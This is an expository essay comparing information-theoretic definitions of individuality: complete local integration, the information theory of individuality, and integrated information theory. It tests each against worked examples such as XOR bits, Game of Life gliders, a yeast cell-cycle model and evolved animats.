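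The constant bits are a counterexample to another claim in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, that an ι-entity and the larger one containing it are always on different levels. If the claim were true, the levels would separate cells from animals. On the 2-bit level, one surviving partition keeps the top row whole and splits the bottom row into single cells. Another divides each row into its first two cells and its last one. The whole top row and its first two cells are therefore on the same level.

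The paper's inconsistent treatment of single variables also makes it unclear how many entities there are. For the constant bits, it describes single cells as trivially integrated but leaves them out of its count of eight ι-entities. Including them would give 14 ι-entities in each history and make every value of every variable in any system an entity. Excluding them means that a system of independent variables contains no entities. Excluding them seems better, because the test works by dividing a candidate into parts, and a single cell can't be divided.

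Biehl considered ways to keep fewer patterns, partly because overlapping entities made it hard for him to define what any one of them perceives. One could keep only blocks of the same size, or only the blocks of a single partition, perhaps the one with the lowest SLI. Integrated information theory similarly allows only one of several overlapping sets to exist.

Keeping only the partition with the lowest SLI works well for the constant bits, where it leaves just the two complete rows. In the noisy system, it gives a single entity covering everything in each of the unchanged histories, which have a combined probability of 94 per cent. The rule would discard the eight strong patterns and keep a very weak one.

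The rule can also fail to prevent overlap, because several partitions may tie for the lowest value. In an invented example, each of three variables is 1 with probability 0.5, any two are both 1 with probability 0.3, and all three are 1 with probability 0.12. For the pattern of three 1s, separating any one variable from the other two gives log₂(0.12 / 0.15), or −0.32 bits. Leaving the pattern undivided gives 0, and dividing it into single variables gives −0.06. The three partitions that separate one variable therefore tie for the lowest value. Each contains a different pair, every pair is an ι-entity, and any two pairs overlap. The probabilities are the same for all three pairs, so the rule would need another way to break the tie.

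### A code for one history

The theorem suggested to the researchers that ι-entities might solve a problem about codes that describe a history block by block, as if the blocks were independent. SLI is the number of extra bits such a code needs, so the partitions on the lowest level give the shortest description. The partitions that survive on that level also divide the history as finely as possible without making the description longer.

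In one history of the noisy system, the top bit flips after step 1 and the bottom bit after step 2. This history has probability 0.000025, so a code based on the true probabilities needs about 15.3 bits to describe it. Describing the six cells separately takes only 6 bits. The best partition pairs the last two cells of the top row and the first two cells of the bottom row, and leaves the other two cells single. This takes 4.06 bits, but the code is less efficient for other histories. Averaged over all histories, it needs 4.28 bits, compared with 2.48 for the code based on the true probabilities.

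Someone might still want such a code if one history mattered more than the rest. The researchers suggest that this is true for humans, who talk about what happened more often than about what might have happened. Describing the history as many independent parts would also leave fewer quantities to learn, which speeds up learning. On this view, the objects into which people divide the past might be related to the ι-entities of the universe's history. They would form a naive code that people could learn quickly without understanding the system in depth. The language of physics might be closer to the most efficient code over all possible histories. The researchers present this as speculation and consider the question open.

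A simpler way to get a short description of one known history is to give it the codeword 0 and begin every other codeword with 1, so that history takes a single bit. The researchers need ι-entities only because they require a code built from independent blocks, and they require that only on the grounds that such a code is easier to learn. To make the case, they would have to show that a learner does better with these blocks than with others, which they have not tried to do.

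Even if the coding problem is the right one, its solution uses only the lowest level. For the constant bits, the best code describes the two complete rows in 2 bits and does not use the six fragments. The paper suggests choosing the level that gives the best rate of learning, which could bring in higher levels. In the constant bits, each additional part would add one bit, up to 6 bits for six parts. But this method would select one level for one purpose, not justify counting every ι-entity on every level. It would also make the choice of entities depend on who is learning and which history matters to them, although a test based on probabilities was supposed to make such interests irrelevant.

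### The cost of checking every partition

Both worked systems have only six variables because the amount of calculation grows so quickly with the number of variables. The number of partitions of a set, its Bell number, grows faster than exponentially, from 203 for six variables to about 52 trillion for twenty. By Biehl's formulas, testing every pattern separately for six two-valued variables requires 27,508 SLI values. Using the theorem to work from whole histories requires 12,992 (203 partitions for each of 64 histories), plus the effort of finding the surviving partitions. This saves about half the evaluations, but their number still grows faster than exponentially.

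Storing the probabilities is a second obstacle. The researchers consider a 7 × 7 Game of Life grid over three time steps, which has 147 variables and therefore 2¹⁴⁷ conceivable trajectories. A 32-bit probability for each one would take up about 10³⁰ petabytes.

That figure applies to an arbitrary system. The Game of Life needs far less because it is deterministic, so counting starting boards is enough. A 7 × 7 grid has 2⁴⁹ of them, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. If all are equally likely, a program could go through the boards and count without storing a table of trajectories, though the computation would still be very large. But the number of partitions stays the same, at roughly 10¹⁸⁸ for 147 variables.

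Neither the paper nor the thesis discusses how to find the lowest SLI without checking each partition individually, but dynamic programming can do it. This standard technique solves small cases first and reuses the answers. For a fixed pattern, it looks for the partition whose blocks have the smallest total surprise, which is the one with the lowest SLI. Once the surprise of every block is known, a history of n variables takes roughly 3ⁿ / 2 steps, which also give the CLI of every pattern in that history. For twenty variables, that is about 1.7 billion steps, instead of checking 52 trillion partitions. The five live cells of a glider over five time steps make up 25 variables, which a computer could handle this way given the probabilities. The full grid would still need about 10⁷⁰ steps.

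Some other measures of integration are much easier to apply to large systems. *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) applies one, a version of integrated information, to one-dimensional cellular automata with 10,000 cells. The study started each automaton from a random state, discarded the first 100 steps and estimated the probabilities from the next 600. The measure was higher at blinkers, gliders and collisions. A map of these values shows where the structure is, but it does not determine whether a glider leaving a collision is one of those that entered it.

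Biehl, Ikegami and Polani doubted that anyone could evaluate their criterion exactly for reasonably large systems, and expected more progress from formal proofs. No later computation or approximation of CLI seems to have appeared. The numerical evidence for the criterion comes from these two pairs of bits over three time steps, plus some values for the finest partition on a 4 × 4 Life grid.

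## Individuals as carriers of information from past to future

Complete local integration treats time like space, while *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) gives time a special role. It proposes that an individual is an aggregate that carries information from its own past into its future. Its measures apply to a set of variables, not to a single pattern, and give an amount in bits instead of a yes or no.

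### Ant colonies and viruses

Biologists usually recognise individuals by a membrane, a shared ancestry or the ability to reproduce. Krakauer and colleagues suspect that a membrane is only one way living things hold together, so a definition based on such features would miss any that hold together differently. They imagine visitors to an exoplanet who must identify individuals from measurements, with little idea of what kind of life to expect.

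The main examples are ant colonies and viruses. Most worker ants never reproduce, and according to the article the colony does not replicate either. It still continues from one season to the next and adapts to changes around it, because a few members reproduce while the rest work. A virus has genes for only a small fraction of the proteins needed to make another virus, and takes the rest from the cell it infects. The active virus therefore consists largely of parts that belong to its host, with no wall separating them from its own. Yet it copies itself, adapts and keeps an identity distinct from the cell's. In both cases the present state constrains later ones, even though reproduction is a poor test of individuality for the colony and a boundary is a poor test for the virus.

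On this view, individuality comes in degrees and can be nested. An organelle is an individual whose environment is the cell, and the cell is an individual whose environment is the body. The formal idea comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a sender transmits a signal to a receiver. Here the sender is an organism now and the receiver is the same organism later. If the amount of information transmitted is close to the maximum possible, that is evidence of an individual.

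### Two ways of dividing the credit

The analyst first divides all the variables into a system S and an environment E. The system's next state, S′, depends on the present states of both, perhaps with some randomness, and so does the environment's next state. What the present tells about S′ is I(S′;S,E), and there are two ways to split this total:

I(S′;S,E) = I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S)

I(S′;S,E) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E)

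The upper line credits the system with everything that its own state predicts, and the environment only with what it adds. The lower line gives the environment first claim. Three of these terms serve as measures:

- Organismal individuality is A* = I(S′;S).
- Colonial individuality is A = I(S′;S|E).
- Environmental determination is nC = I(S′;E|S). The letters stand for "not closed".

A system with an nC of zero is informationally closed, meaning that once the system's present state is known, the environment's present state adds no information about the system's next state. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) explains that, loosely speaking, one can describe such a system without reference to its environment. The preprint version of the theory, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), proves that the earlier states of a closed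 system do not help predict it once its present state is known. The environment can still affect a closed system, but any such effect is already predictable from the system's own state.

The colonial measure is older than its name. Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost proposed it in *Autonomy* (2008) as a tentative measure of how far a system governs itself. They conditioned on the history of the environment as well as its present state. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes the measure as a difference between two entropies:

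A = H(S′|E) − H(S′|S,E)

where E can include as many past states of the environment as one likes. H(S′|E) is the uncertainty about the system's next state that remains for someone who knows the environment. Biehl and Polani, in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, explain that it measures non-heteronomy, which means that the environment does not determine the system. This is not enough for autonomy, because a coin tossed afresh at every step is also impossible to predict from its environment. Subtracting H(S′|S,E) removes such randomness. For the coin both entropies are 1 bit, so A is zero.

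The measure works well if the system cannot influence its environment. But suppose a bit keeps its value and also writes it into the environment at every step. Anyone who knows the environment then knows the bit, so A is zero even though the bit controls everything. For systems in full control, *Autonomy* therefore recommends A*. In 2008, A and A* were two estimates of the same property, suited to different causal circumstances, but by 2020 they had become measures of two kinds of individual.

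### Four systems of one bit

Simple cases show how the three measures differ. Let S and E each be a fair bit whose present values together determine S′ completely, so the total to be divided is always 1 bit.

| System | A* | A | nC | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S copies itself, and E is unrelated | 1 | 1 | 0 | Unique to the system |
| S copies E, which is random at every step | 0 | 0 | 1 | Unique to the environment |
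| S becomes 1 exactly when S and E differ (XOR), with E random at every step | 0 | 1 | 1 | Synergistic |
| S copies itself and always equals E | 1 | 0 | 0 | Shared |

In the XOR system, S and E provide information about S′ only when both are known. The bit they provide together counts towards both A and nC, because each measures the information one source adds once the other is known. When S always equals E, either source is sufficient on its own and the other adds nothing, so A* is 1 bit while A and nC are zero.

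Each system isolates one of the four kinds of information that two sources can provide about a third variable. Only one source provides unique information, either source alone provides shared information, and only the two in combination provide synergistic information. Krakauer and colleagues express their measures in these terms:

A* = shared + unique to the system

A = synergistic + unique to the system

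nC = synergistic + unique to the environment

The names come from this. An organism has adapted to its surroundings, so it shares much information with them, in addition to the information it alone holds. Microbes share little and regulate themselves through continual interaction with their surroundings, which makes them colonial individuals. A high nC fits structures such as vortices driven by an external temperature gradient.

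The difference A* − A, called non-trivial informational closure, equals shared minus synergistic information. In rough terms, *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (2020) describes it as the case where the environment helps to predict the system, but the system's own past would have given the same prediction. The difference is +1 bit when S always equals E and −1 bit for XOR. Synergy lowers the difference, so the 2014 preprint was wrong to predict high values for communities in complex synergistic relationships with their environment. The 2020 article corrects this by assigning colonies to A.

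The system in which S always equals E also shows why two measures of autonomy were needed. At least three mechanisms produce the same probabilities. S may keep its value and copy it to E, E may keep its value while S copies it, or both may keep a value they happened to share at the start. In the second mechanism, S has no memory, yet its organismal score is still 1 bit. *Autonomy* offers a "causal" version of the measure that can resolve such cases, but only if the analyst already knows how the variables interact.

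### A disputed decomposition

Nobody disputes how much of each kind of information the four systems contain, because only one assignment avoids negative amounts. Most systems allow more than one such assignment. There are four unknown amounts but only three equations, one for the total and one for each source alone, so a further definition has to fix one of the four amounts.

Suppose that S and E start as independent fair bits and that S′ is 1 only if both are 1. Each source alone gives about 0.31 bits about S′, and the two together give 0.81. The information they share about S′ could be anything from zero to 0.31 bits. Under a measure that Bertschinger and others published in 2014, it is 0.31 bits, which leaves neither source with unique information. Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, adopt axioms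 under which independent sources share nothing, so each source's 0.31 bits are all unique. They add that no workable formula yet satisfies all their axioms. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and use the decomposition only to support intuition. The values of A*, A and nC do not depend on how the information is decomposed, but reading A* as evidence of adaptation does, because that requires knowing how much of A* is shared.

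It is also unclear whether synergy should count as autonomy. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, point out that a system needs the environment's state to use synergistic information, which might count against its independence. They suggest that the information unique to the system may be the better measure, in which case the XOR system would have no autonomy.

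### A simulation with two units

Krakauer and colleagues tested their measures on a system and an environment of one unit each, with values −1 and +1. The probability of the system's next value is

p(s′|s,e) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2s′(δ + αs + βe + γse)])

where α is the influence of the system's own last value, β that of the environment and γ that of the two in combination, while δ is a constant bias. A strong α alone gives the self-copying bit, a strong β alone gives the bit that copies its environment, and a strong γ alone gives XOR with its outputs reversed. They varied these three parameters in two environments. One was random at every step. The other had a memory, with a self-influence of 2, so it kept its value about 98 per cent of the time.

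With γ at zero, organismal and colonial individuality appeared most readily at high α and β, where the two were hard to distinguish. As γ rose, they separated. Colonial individuality was clearest at low α and β, where most of what persisted came from interaction, and organismal individuality survived only at high α. In the random environment, though, the equation implies that A* comes entirely from self-influence. A very strong α alone gives an A* of 1 bit, but adding an equally strong β reduces it to 0.19 bits, because the system's next value is random whenever the two units disagree.

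The environment with a memory produced high A* and low A and nC when β was strong and γ was low. Krakauer and colleagues say the system has internalised the flow of information from the environment. In the extreme case, where β is very strong and the other influences are zero, the system copies the environment's previous state. A* is then about 0.87 bits, A is zero and nC is about 0.13. But this system has no memory, and its present state predicts its next one only because the environment changes slowly. A thermometer in a gradually warming room would get a high organismal score for the same reason, so A* alone is hard to accept as a measure of individuality.

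A gives a more convincing result in an experiment by Ingel and colleagues. They trained neural networks to reproduce a repeating sequence of three symbols and hid the sequence from the networks part of the time. As they hid it more often, the networks had to rely more on memory, and A's share of the total information rose almost steadily. This supports A as a measure of self-reliance, but the experiment does not test whether A can find an individual, because the researchers had decided in advance that the network's memory was the system.

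### Finding the boundary

To find an individual, Krakauer and colleagues suggest starting with a small set of variables and moving others into it from the environment. If individuality rises and environmental determination falls, the added variables probably belong. If adding them gains no information, they were part of the environment. Let D be the added variables, D′ their next state and R what remains of the environment. The new values are

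A*(new) = A* + I(D′;S|S′) + I(S′,D′;D|S)

nC(new) = nC − I(S′;D|S) + I(D′;R|D,S′,S)

In the four-cell system, where left and right exchange values at every step, the left place alone has an A* of zero and an nC of 1 bit. Adding the right place raises A* to 2 bits and lowers nC to zero, so the procedure joins the two places. Complete local integration instead finds two separate patterns, each crossing from one place to the other. A* and nC cannot track these crossings because they compare the same variables at successive steps.

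Conditional mutual information is never negative, so adding variables to a candidate individual cannot lower A*. The same holds for A. Without a penalty for size, the whole system therefore always gets the highest score on both measures. Krakauer and colleagues concede that neither measure can locate a precise boundary and that such a penalty would be needed. They do not propose one, and they leave an optimal search algorithm for later work.

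Two independent fair bits that each copy themselves, in an unrelated environment, illustrate the problem. Each bit has an A* and an A of 1 bit and an nC of zero. The pair has an A* and an A of 2 bits, and its nC is also zero. By A* and A, the pair is therefore a better individual than either bit alone, even though the bits are unrelated. All three measures compare a set with its environment, and none tests whether the set consists of independent parts. Under complete local integration, two such bits do not form one entity.

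The preprint seems to deny that this can happen, stating that including a second individual's limbs is unlikely to improve the prediction of an organism. That is true if only the organism is being predicted. But the formula for A* measures how well the enlarged set predicts its own future, including that of the added limbs, and the limbs' current state predicts their future well enough.

Requiring nC to fall as well gives some protection. An independent addition carries no information about S′, so the term subtracted from nC is zero and nC cannot fall. Someone who starts from one of the two bits would therefore never add the other, but someone who starts from the pair gets a high score and no reason to divide it. One remedy is a separate test for independence, such as multi-information, which is zero for this pair. Albantakis lists it alongside the measures of autonomy. But multi-information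 at a single moment can also be zero for bits that interact. If X keeps its value and Y becomes X XOR Y, the two can be independent at every step, even though X helps determine every new value of Y.

### Things that never change

A* and A cannot exceed the entropy of S′. An object that is always in the same state has zero entropy, so it scores zero however long it lasts. This is odd for a theory that starts from persistence. Krakauer and colleagues could reply that they mean individuals to be processes rather than stationary objects. The score also depends on which other states were possible. A binary variable that never changes scores 1 bit if its starting value was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and zero if that value was certain from the start.

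Neither point helps with organisms that keep their internal state steady. The article connects individuality with homeostasis, the mechanisms that keep this state from drifting. But the more exactly an animal regulates its temperature, the less that temperature varies and the less information it can carry forward. A perfectly constant temperature would carry none. A defender would have to look for the individual in the regulating variables, which must change when conditions do.

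### Dependence on what happened to be observed

A*, A and nC use the probabilities of the states that the system and its environment actually visit. Yang and colleagues object that these probabilities depend on the starting conditions and on how long the process has run, although how a living thing responds to its environment should not. Albantakis likewise concludes that such values are not intrinsic to a system, since they change with the test environment.

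In the XOR system, A* depends on how often E is 1, even though the rule for S stays the same. When E is 1 half the time, A* is zero. When E is 1 only a tenth of the time, S usually keeps its value, and A* rises to 0.53 bits. When E is always 0, A* is 1 bit and nC is zero, exactly as for a bit that copies itself. In one experiment, Ingel and colleagues found that making the starting states random instead of fixed changed the measures considerably during the first half of training, even with the same behaviour.

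Perhaps a measure of individuality should depend on the environment in this way, since a virus is an individual only where there are cells to infect. But the result then describes the system and its environment together, and a change in the weather could change what kind of individual the system is.

Yang and colleagues remove the dependence by intervening. They set S and E to every combination of values equally often, whatever the system would have done on its own, and calculate the information about S′. This quantity is called effective information (EI). From it they define flexibility:

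flexibility = EI(S,E→S′) − EI(S→S′) − EI(E→S′)

The intervention makes S and E independent, so the axioms for shared information make it zero, and flexibility equals the synergistic information. Flexibility also equals A − A*, the negative of non-trivial informational closure, when both are calculated with the intervened probabilities. It is 1 bit for XOR, regardless of how often E would naturally be 1, and zero for a bit that copies itself or its environment. The intervention also distinguishes two of the mechanisms that kept S equal to E, because all the effective information comes from S when S copies itself and from E when S copies E.

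They calculated flexibility for all 256 of the simplest one-dimensional cellular automata and found that it tended to rise with the complexity of their behaviour. They also used 63 published models of gene networks, in which feedback loops had the highest average flexibility of all arrangements of three genes. More flexible groups of genes tended to respond more to changes in their environment (correlation 0.487). In a third test, on a small artificial network, flexibility was close to zero when either the system or the environment dominated, and highest when their influences were balanced.

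The reformulation changes what the theory measures. An organism that has adapted to its surroundings carries shared information about them, and the organismal measure was meant mainly to capture this information. The intervention removes it, because S and E no longer have a common history. The uniform probabilities also give environments the system would never meet as much weight as any others. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) instead combines interventions with a measure of information that applies to a single history.

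Flexibility does not determine an individual's boundary either. Yang and colleagues present it as a sign of lifelike behaviour in a system that has already been chosen. Two unrelated XOR systems, each with its own environment, have a combined flexibility of 2 bits, so grouping them gives a higher score than either has alone, even though they are independent.

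## Individuals as maxima of integrated cause and effect

In integrated information theory (IIT), a set of units is scored by how much its parts determine one another's states. The score is zero if some way of separating the parts makes no difference, so two unrelated systems cannot form one individual, however much information they carry together. When high-scoring sets overlap, only the one with the highest score counts as an individual, called a complex. Giulio Tononi developed IIT as a theory of consciousness, but its rule for identifying individuals can be assessed separately from that claim.

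### How the measure developed

Tononi and Olaf Sporns published an early version in 2003. They split a set of units in two, fed random noise into one part and measured how much the other part's states varied in response. Then they did the same in the other direction and added the two results. The set's integrated information was this sum for the split at which the parts affected each other least. *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* credits this work, and a 2008 version by David Balduzzi and Tononi, with the weakest-link approach that complete local integration also uses.

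The 2008 version gave each state of a system its own value, which measured how far the present state narrows down the possible previous states, beyond what the parts do separately. Both this version and the earlier one allowed a small complex with a high score to lie inside a larger complex with a lower score. The 2014 version ruled out this nesting and considered effects as well as causes.

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the current framework in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023) examined how the framework determines a system's borders.

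### Scoring a set of units

The method starts with the probability of each possible next state given each present state. Researchers obtain these probabilities by intervention, putting the system into each state in turn and recording what follows. All states get equal weight, including those the system would never reach by itself.

The four-cell system, in which left and right exchange values at every step, is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, left is now 1, right is 0, and the candidate set contains both places.

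One first looks for the next state that the present state s does most to bring about. Each possible next state e gets the value

p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p(e) ]

where p(e) is the average probability of e over all present states. The logarithm measures how much s raises the probability of e, and the factor in front reduces the value if s leaves the outcome uncertain. Here "left 0, right 1" follows with certainty and has an average probability of ¼, so its value is log₂ 4 = 2. A similar formula selects the previous state c that best accounts for s:

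p(c | s) × log₂ [ p(s | c) / p(s) ]

Bayes' rule gives the first factor, starting from equal probabilities for all previous states. The best previous state is also "left 0, right 1", and its value is again 2.

One then cuts the set into parts. A cut replaces the signals between parts with noise, so the receiving units get every possible input equally often. It can sever the signals in one direction or in both. The losses on the effect side and the cause side are

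φ_e = p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p_cut(e | s) ]

φ_c = p(c | s) × log₂ [ p(s | c) / p_cut(s | c) ]

Negative losses count as zero, and the value for that cut is the smaller of the two losses. Cutting only the signal from right to left makes left's next value a coin toss, so the probability of the effect state falls from 1 to ½, a loss of 1. Cutting both signals lowers it to ¼, a loss of 2.

The score of the set, φ_s, is its total loss at the weakest cut, which is the cut with the smallest loss per connection it could sever. The division is needed because larger cuts tend to cause larger losses just by severing more connections. In this example every cut loses 1 per connection, and the tie goes to the cut with the largest total loss, so the pair has a φ_s of 2.

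A cut can remove the influence between two parts in just one direction, so every part of a complex must both influence the rest and respond to it. If a unit sends signals to the others but receives none, any larger set that includes it scores zero.

The last step is to compare overlapping sets. The left unit alone scores zero because its next value depends only on the right unit, which now counts as background, so the pair has the highest score. In a larger system, the search would set the highest-scoring set aside and start again with the remaining units.

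IIT thus joins the two places, whereas complete local integration gives two separate crossings. IIT joins them because its measure covers one step back and one step forward from the present state, and each place depends on the other over one step.

IIT identifies two independent bits that each keep their value as two separate individuals, a distinction that the measures of Krakauer and colleagues miss. Cutting between the bits loses nothing, so the pair scores zero, while each bit alone scores 1.

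### Networks in which one set wins

Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three noisy units: a, which is off, and B and C, which are on. The pair of a and B has a φ_s of 0.17, all three together have 0.13, and a alone has 0.04. The pair is the complex, and it excludes the larger set and the single unit even though both have positive φ_s.

The eight-unit network in *System Integrated Information* divides into three complexes. Units A to E form a ring of strong connections, F mostly influences itself, and G and H mostly influence each other but are very noisy. F has the highest score, 0.49, and is selected first, followed by the ring with 0.12 and then G and H with 0.06. As the ring is built up from A, the score stays low through the first four units, because the last unit can always be detached without cutting a strong connection. The score rises sharply when the fifth unit closes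 the ring, and adding F, G or H lowers it again.

A complex also depends on what its units could have done. In a five-unit network from Albantakis and colleagues, a unit that happens to be off still belongs to the complex. If someone fixes that unit so that it can never switch on, the complex shrinks to the other four. The unit is off in both cases, so an observer who saw only its state could not tell whether the complex had four units or five.

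### Why certainty now counts against a system

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, revised the score so that a system's current state must also leave more than one outcome possible. They argue that a bit that always keeps its value cannot make a difference to itself, because nothing else could have happened. They measure the alternatives by the surprise of the selected effect state e and cause state c given the current state s, which is −log₂ p(e | s) for the effect and −log₂ p(c | s) for the cause. A set's score can't exceed either surprise, so a fully deterministic system, where p(e | s) = 1, scores zero.

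The revision changes the results for the simple systems above. The values in this table are original calculations from the two sets of formulas, except for the peak for a single bit, which is a published value.

| System | φ_s, 2023 | φ_s, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One bit that always keeps its value | 1 | 0 |
| One bit that keeps its value with probability 0.744 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Two places that exchange values without error | 2 | 0 |
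| Two places that exchange values, each correctly nine times in ten | 1.37 | 0.30 |

The new formula gives a single bit a value of at most 0.43, because a more reliable bit has fewer alternatives and a less reliable one does less to determine its next state.

The Game of Life is deterministic, so under the revised requirement no set of its cells can be a complex, whether or not the cells form a glider. Mayner and colleagues point out that alternatives can reappear in a coarser description, where one large-scale state covers many small-scale ones. The requirement still fits awkwardly with the rest of the method. It counts only alternatives that the present state leaves open, whereas the formulas rely on an experimenter who puts the system into states it would not reach by itself. By the formulas' standard, a deterministic bit does affect its own future.

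### The yeast cell cycle

In *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017) applied IIT to a model of cell division in fission yeast. The model has nine proteins, each present or absent. A protein's next state depends on whether the proteins that activate it outweigh those that inhibit it. The study used the 2014 version of IIT, whose score Φ compares all the causes and effects within a set before and after a cut. Its Φ values are therefore not comparable with φ_s.

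One protein, SK, sends signals to the others and receives none, so it cannot belong to a complex. In the state that represents completed division, the set of the other eight proteins had the highest Φ, 0.431. Two smaller sets were local maxima, meaning roughly that they had a higher Φ than similar sets. One had three proteins and a Φ of 0.090, and the other had six proteins and a Φ of 0.001. The set of eight remained a local maximum in all eight states of the division cycle for which the researchers could calculate Φ.

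They then removed every connection not needed to reproduce the cycle. The stripped-down network went through the same states, but its Φ was zero. Its largest integrated set had six proteins, which was a local maximum in only three of the eight states. Two networks can therefore go through the same states while only one of them has a stable border.

Much of this result follows from the wiring alone. SK had to fall outside because it receives no signals, and the set of eight had to score zero in the stripped-down network because two proteins send no signals there. The model also contains only proteins that biologists had already picked out as regulators of division, so the method had little to exclude. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that a real test would need a model of the whole cell and its surroundings. They add that the cell membrane might lie outside the border, as a background condition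 that helps the cell to live.

The three-protein set consists of the proteins that, when held in their final state one at a time, each make the model reach completed division from more starting states. The researchers use this set to make a more specific prediction, that disabling all three genes would have an effect greater than the sum of the separate effects.

Under the 2026 revision, every set of proteins in the model would score zero because the model is deterministic. This undermines the whole analysis at this level of description.

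### Artificial animals

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, evolved small networks of logic gates to play a game of catching some falling blocks and avoiding others. Tasks that required more memory led to networks with more irreducible mechanisms and higher Φ, according to the summary of the results in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2015). Highly integrated networks also did better than modular or one-way ones because they fitted more mechanisms into the same number of units and connections.

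Integration was useful but not necessary. For their follow-up, Albantakis and Tononi selected networks that had adapted perfectly to a task, and some of these were modular, with a Φ of zero. By IIT's standard, such a network is not one individual, although it controls a single artificial animal that performs the task without a mistake. The experiments are better evidence that integration helps a network perform its task than that a complex has the same border as an animal.

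### Gliders as units of a coarser description

Balduzzi applied related ideas to cellular automata in *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (2011). He groups cells at different places and times into larger units and looks for the grouping that best describes how the automaton produced a particular output. His measure, excess information, compares the information a mechanism generates with the information its submechanisms generate.

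In an XOR gate, for example, the output carries 1 bit of information about the two inputs together and none about either input alone, so the entire bit is excess.

A grouping counts as emergent only if each unit generates excess information about the units that influence it, and the units it influences generate excess information about it. Excess information is based on effective information, which picks out the paths of gliders in Balduzzi's examples.

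Because the units extend over time, this approach comes closer to complete local integration than the rest of IIT does. Balduzzi defines the best grouping for a particular output, so different histories can have different groupings, contrary to Biehl and colleagues' 2016 objection that the approach fixes one grouping for all histories. In their 2017 paper, they identified a more important difference, which is that Balduzzi's units depend on their interactions with other units. The same pattern, unlike an ι-entity, may therefore be an entity in one history and not in another.

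### One individual or several

Under the exclusion rule, only one of several overlapping sets can be a complex, which gives every complex a definite border. It also means that a cell and an animal cannot both be individuals while the cell is part of the animal. The one with the lower score is not an individual.

In a six-unit network from Albantakis and colleagues, all six units together have a φ_s of 0.15, but a subset of four has 0.27. The four therefore form one complex, and the other two form a separate complex with a low φ_s. The researchers agree that the six units behave as a highly integrated whole to an outside observer, but they say the theory concerns what exists for the system itself, and that of several competing sets, the one that exists is the one that exists the most.

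Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, defend exclusion with two further arguments. The first is that if a mechanism belonged to several overlapping systems, the difference it makes would be counted more than once. The second is that assuming one system is simpler than assuming many. Neither argument settles whether a cell within an animal is also an individual. A heart cell keeps itself alive and helps keep the animal alive, and saying so counts nothing twice unless we add the two effects together. The appeal to simplicity works only if nothing is lost by leaving out the cell, and biologists would lose a great deal. The strongest reason for exclusion is that an experience has definite contents, but this concerns consciousness and has no bearing on which living things are individuals.

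IIT researchers relax the exclusion rule when they study biology. The yeast study treats its three-protein set as an important subsystem, though it lies entirely within the winning set of eight. Marshall and colleagues say that local maxima may be of biological interest even if exclusion rules them out as complexes. Accepting local maxima would let both cells and animals count as individuals, but it would make the boundary between individuals and other sets somewhat less definite. The six-protein set in yeast is also a local maximum, with a Φ of only 0.001, and IIT sets no minimum Φ for a local maximum to count.

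### The choice of units and scale

The method needs a list of units before it can look for borders among them, and the result can depend on that list. Albantakis and colleagues compare three devices that count to eight. Each has three binary units and goes through the same cycle of eight overall states, but the devices represent the stages with different combinations of unit values. Two of them are three-unit complexes with a φ_s of 2. In the third, signals run from one unit to the other two but not back, so it divides into three complexes. Someone who knew only how the eight stages follow one another could not tell whether the device was one individual or three. The theory requires units to be things that one can observe and manipulate independently, so they cannot be chosen for convenience. The devices are deterministic, so under the 2026 formula each would score zero as a whole.

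Even with real physical units, one has to choose a scale. A brain can be described as atoms, neurons or regions, and *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) notes that agents are typically large-scale. IIT applies exclusion here too, so the right scale is the one with the highest score. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis, William Marshall and Tononi showed in 2016 that this need not be the finest scale, because grouping noisy or redundant units can make their joint behaviour more definite.

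Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, grouped units into black boxes, described only by their inputs and outputs. In one system, Φ peaked at three scales, with values of 0.453 for the basic logic gates, 0.080 for groups averaging 2.75 gates and 2.333 for groups averaging 11. Most other groupings had a Φ of zero, so grouping does not automatically produce high scores at larger scales.

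If any grouping were allowed, however, unrelated parts could be made into an integrated system. Recent work on "intrinsic units" prevents this by requiring a large-scale unit to be more integrated than any system one could form from part of it, but not necessarily more integrated than the larger system it belongs to. Under this theory, a cell can therefore count as a unit of an animal, though still not as an individual.

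The best scale also depends on the version of the formula. In a two-gate example from 2024, each gate switches on only if both are on, with an error rate of 5 per cent. Under the earlier formula, the two gates scored higher as one large unit than as two small ones. Mayner and colleagues found that under the new formula the large unit scores higher only if the error rate is above 9.6 per cent. At 5 per cent, once the large unit is off, it stays off more than 99 per cent of the time, which leaves it almost no alternatives.

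### Several answers for one system

Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, showed that the 2014 version often fails to give a single value of Φ. Calculating Φ requires finding, for each mechanism, the group of units it affects most and the group that most affects it. The definition has no rule for choosing between tied groups, although the choice changes Φ. The standard software, PyPhi, uses the largest of the tied groups, or the first one it finds if several are that size.

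Hanson and Walker wrote a program that computes Φ for every choice. For the three-protein set in yeast, whose published Φ is 0.090, they found 244 valid values between 0 and 0.83. Since zero is among them, the definition does not determine whether the set is integrated. Of ten published systems, only one had a unique value, and three had both zero and positive values. One of those three was a four-gate system from the 2016 work on scale.

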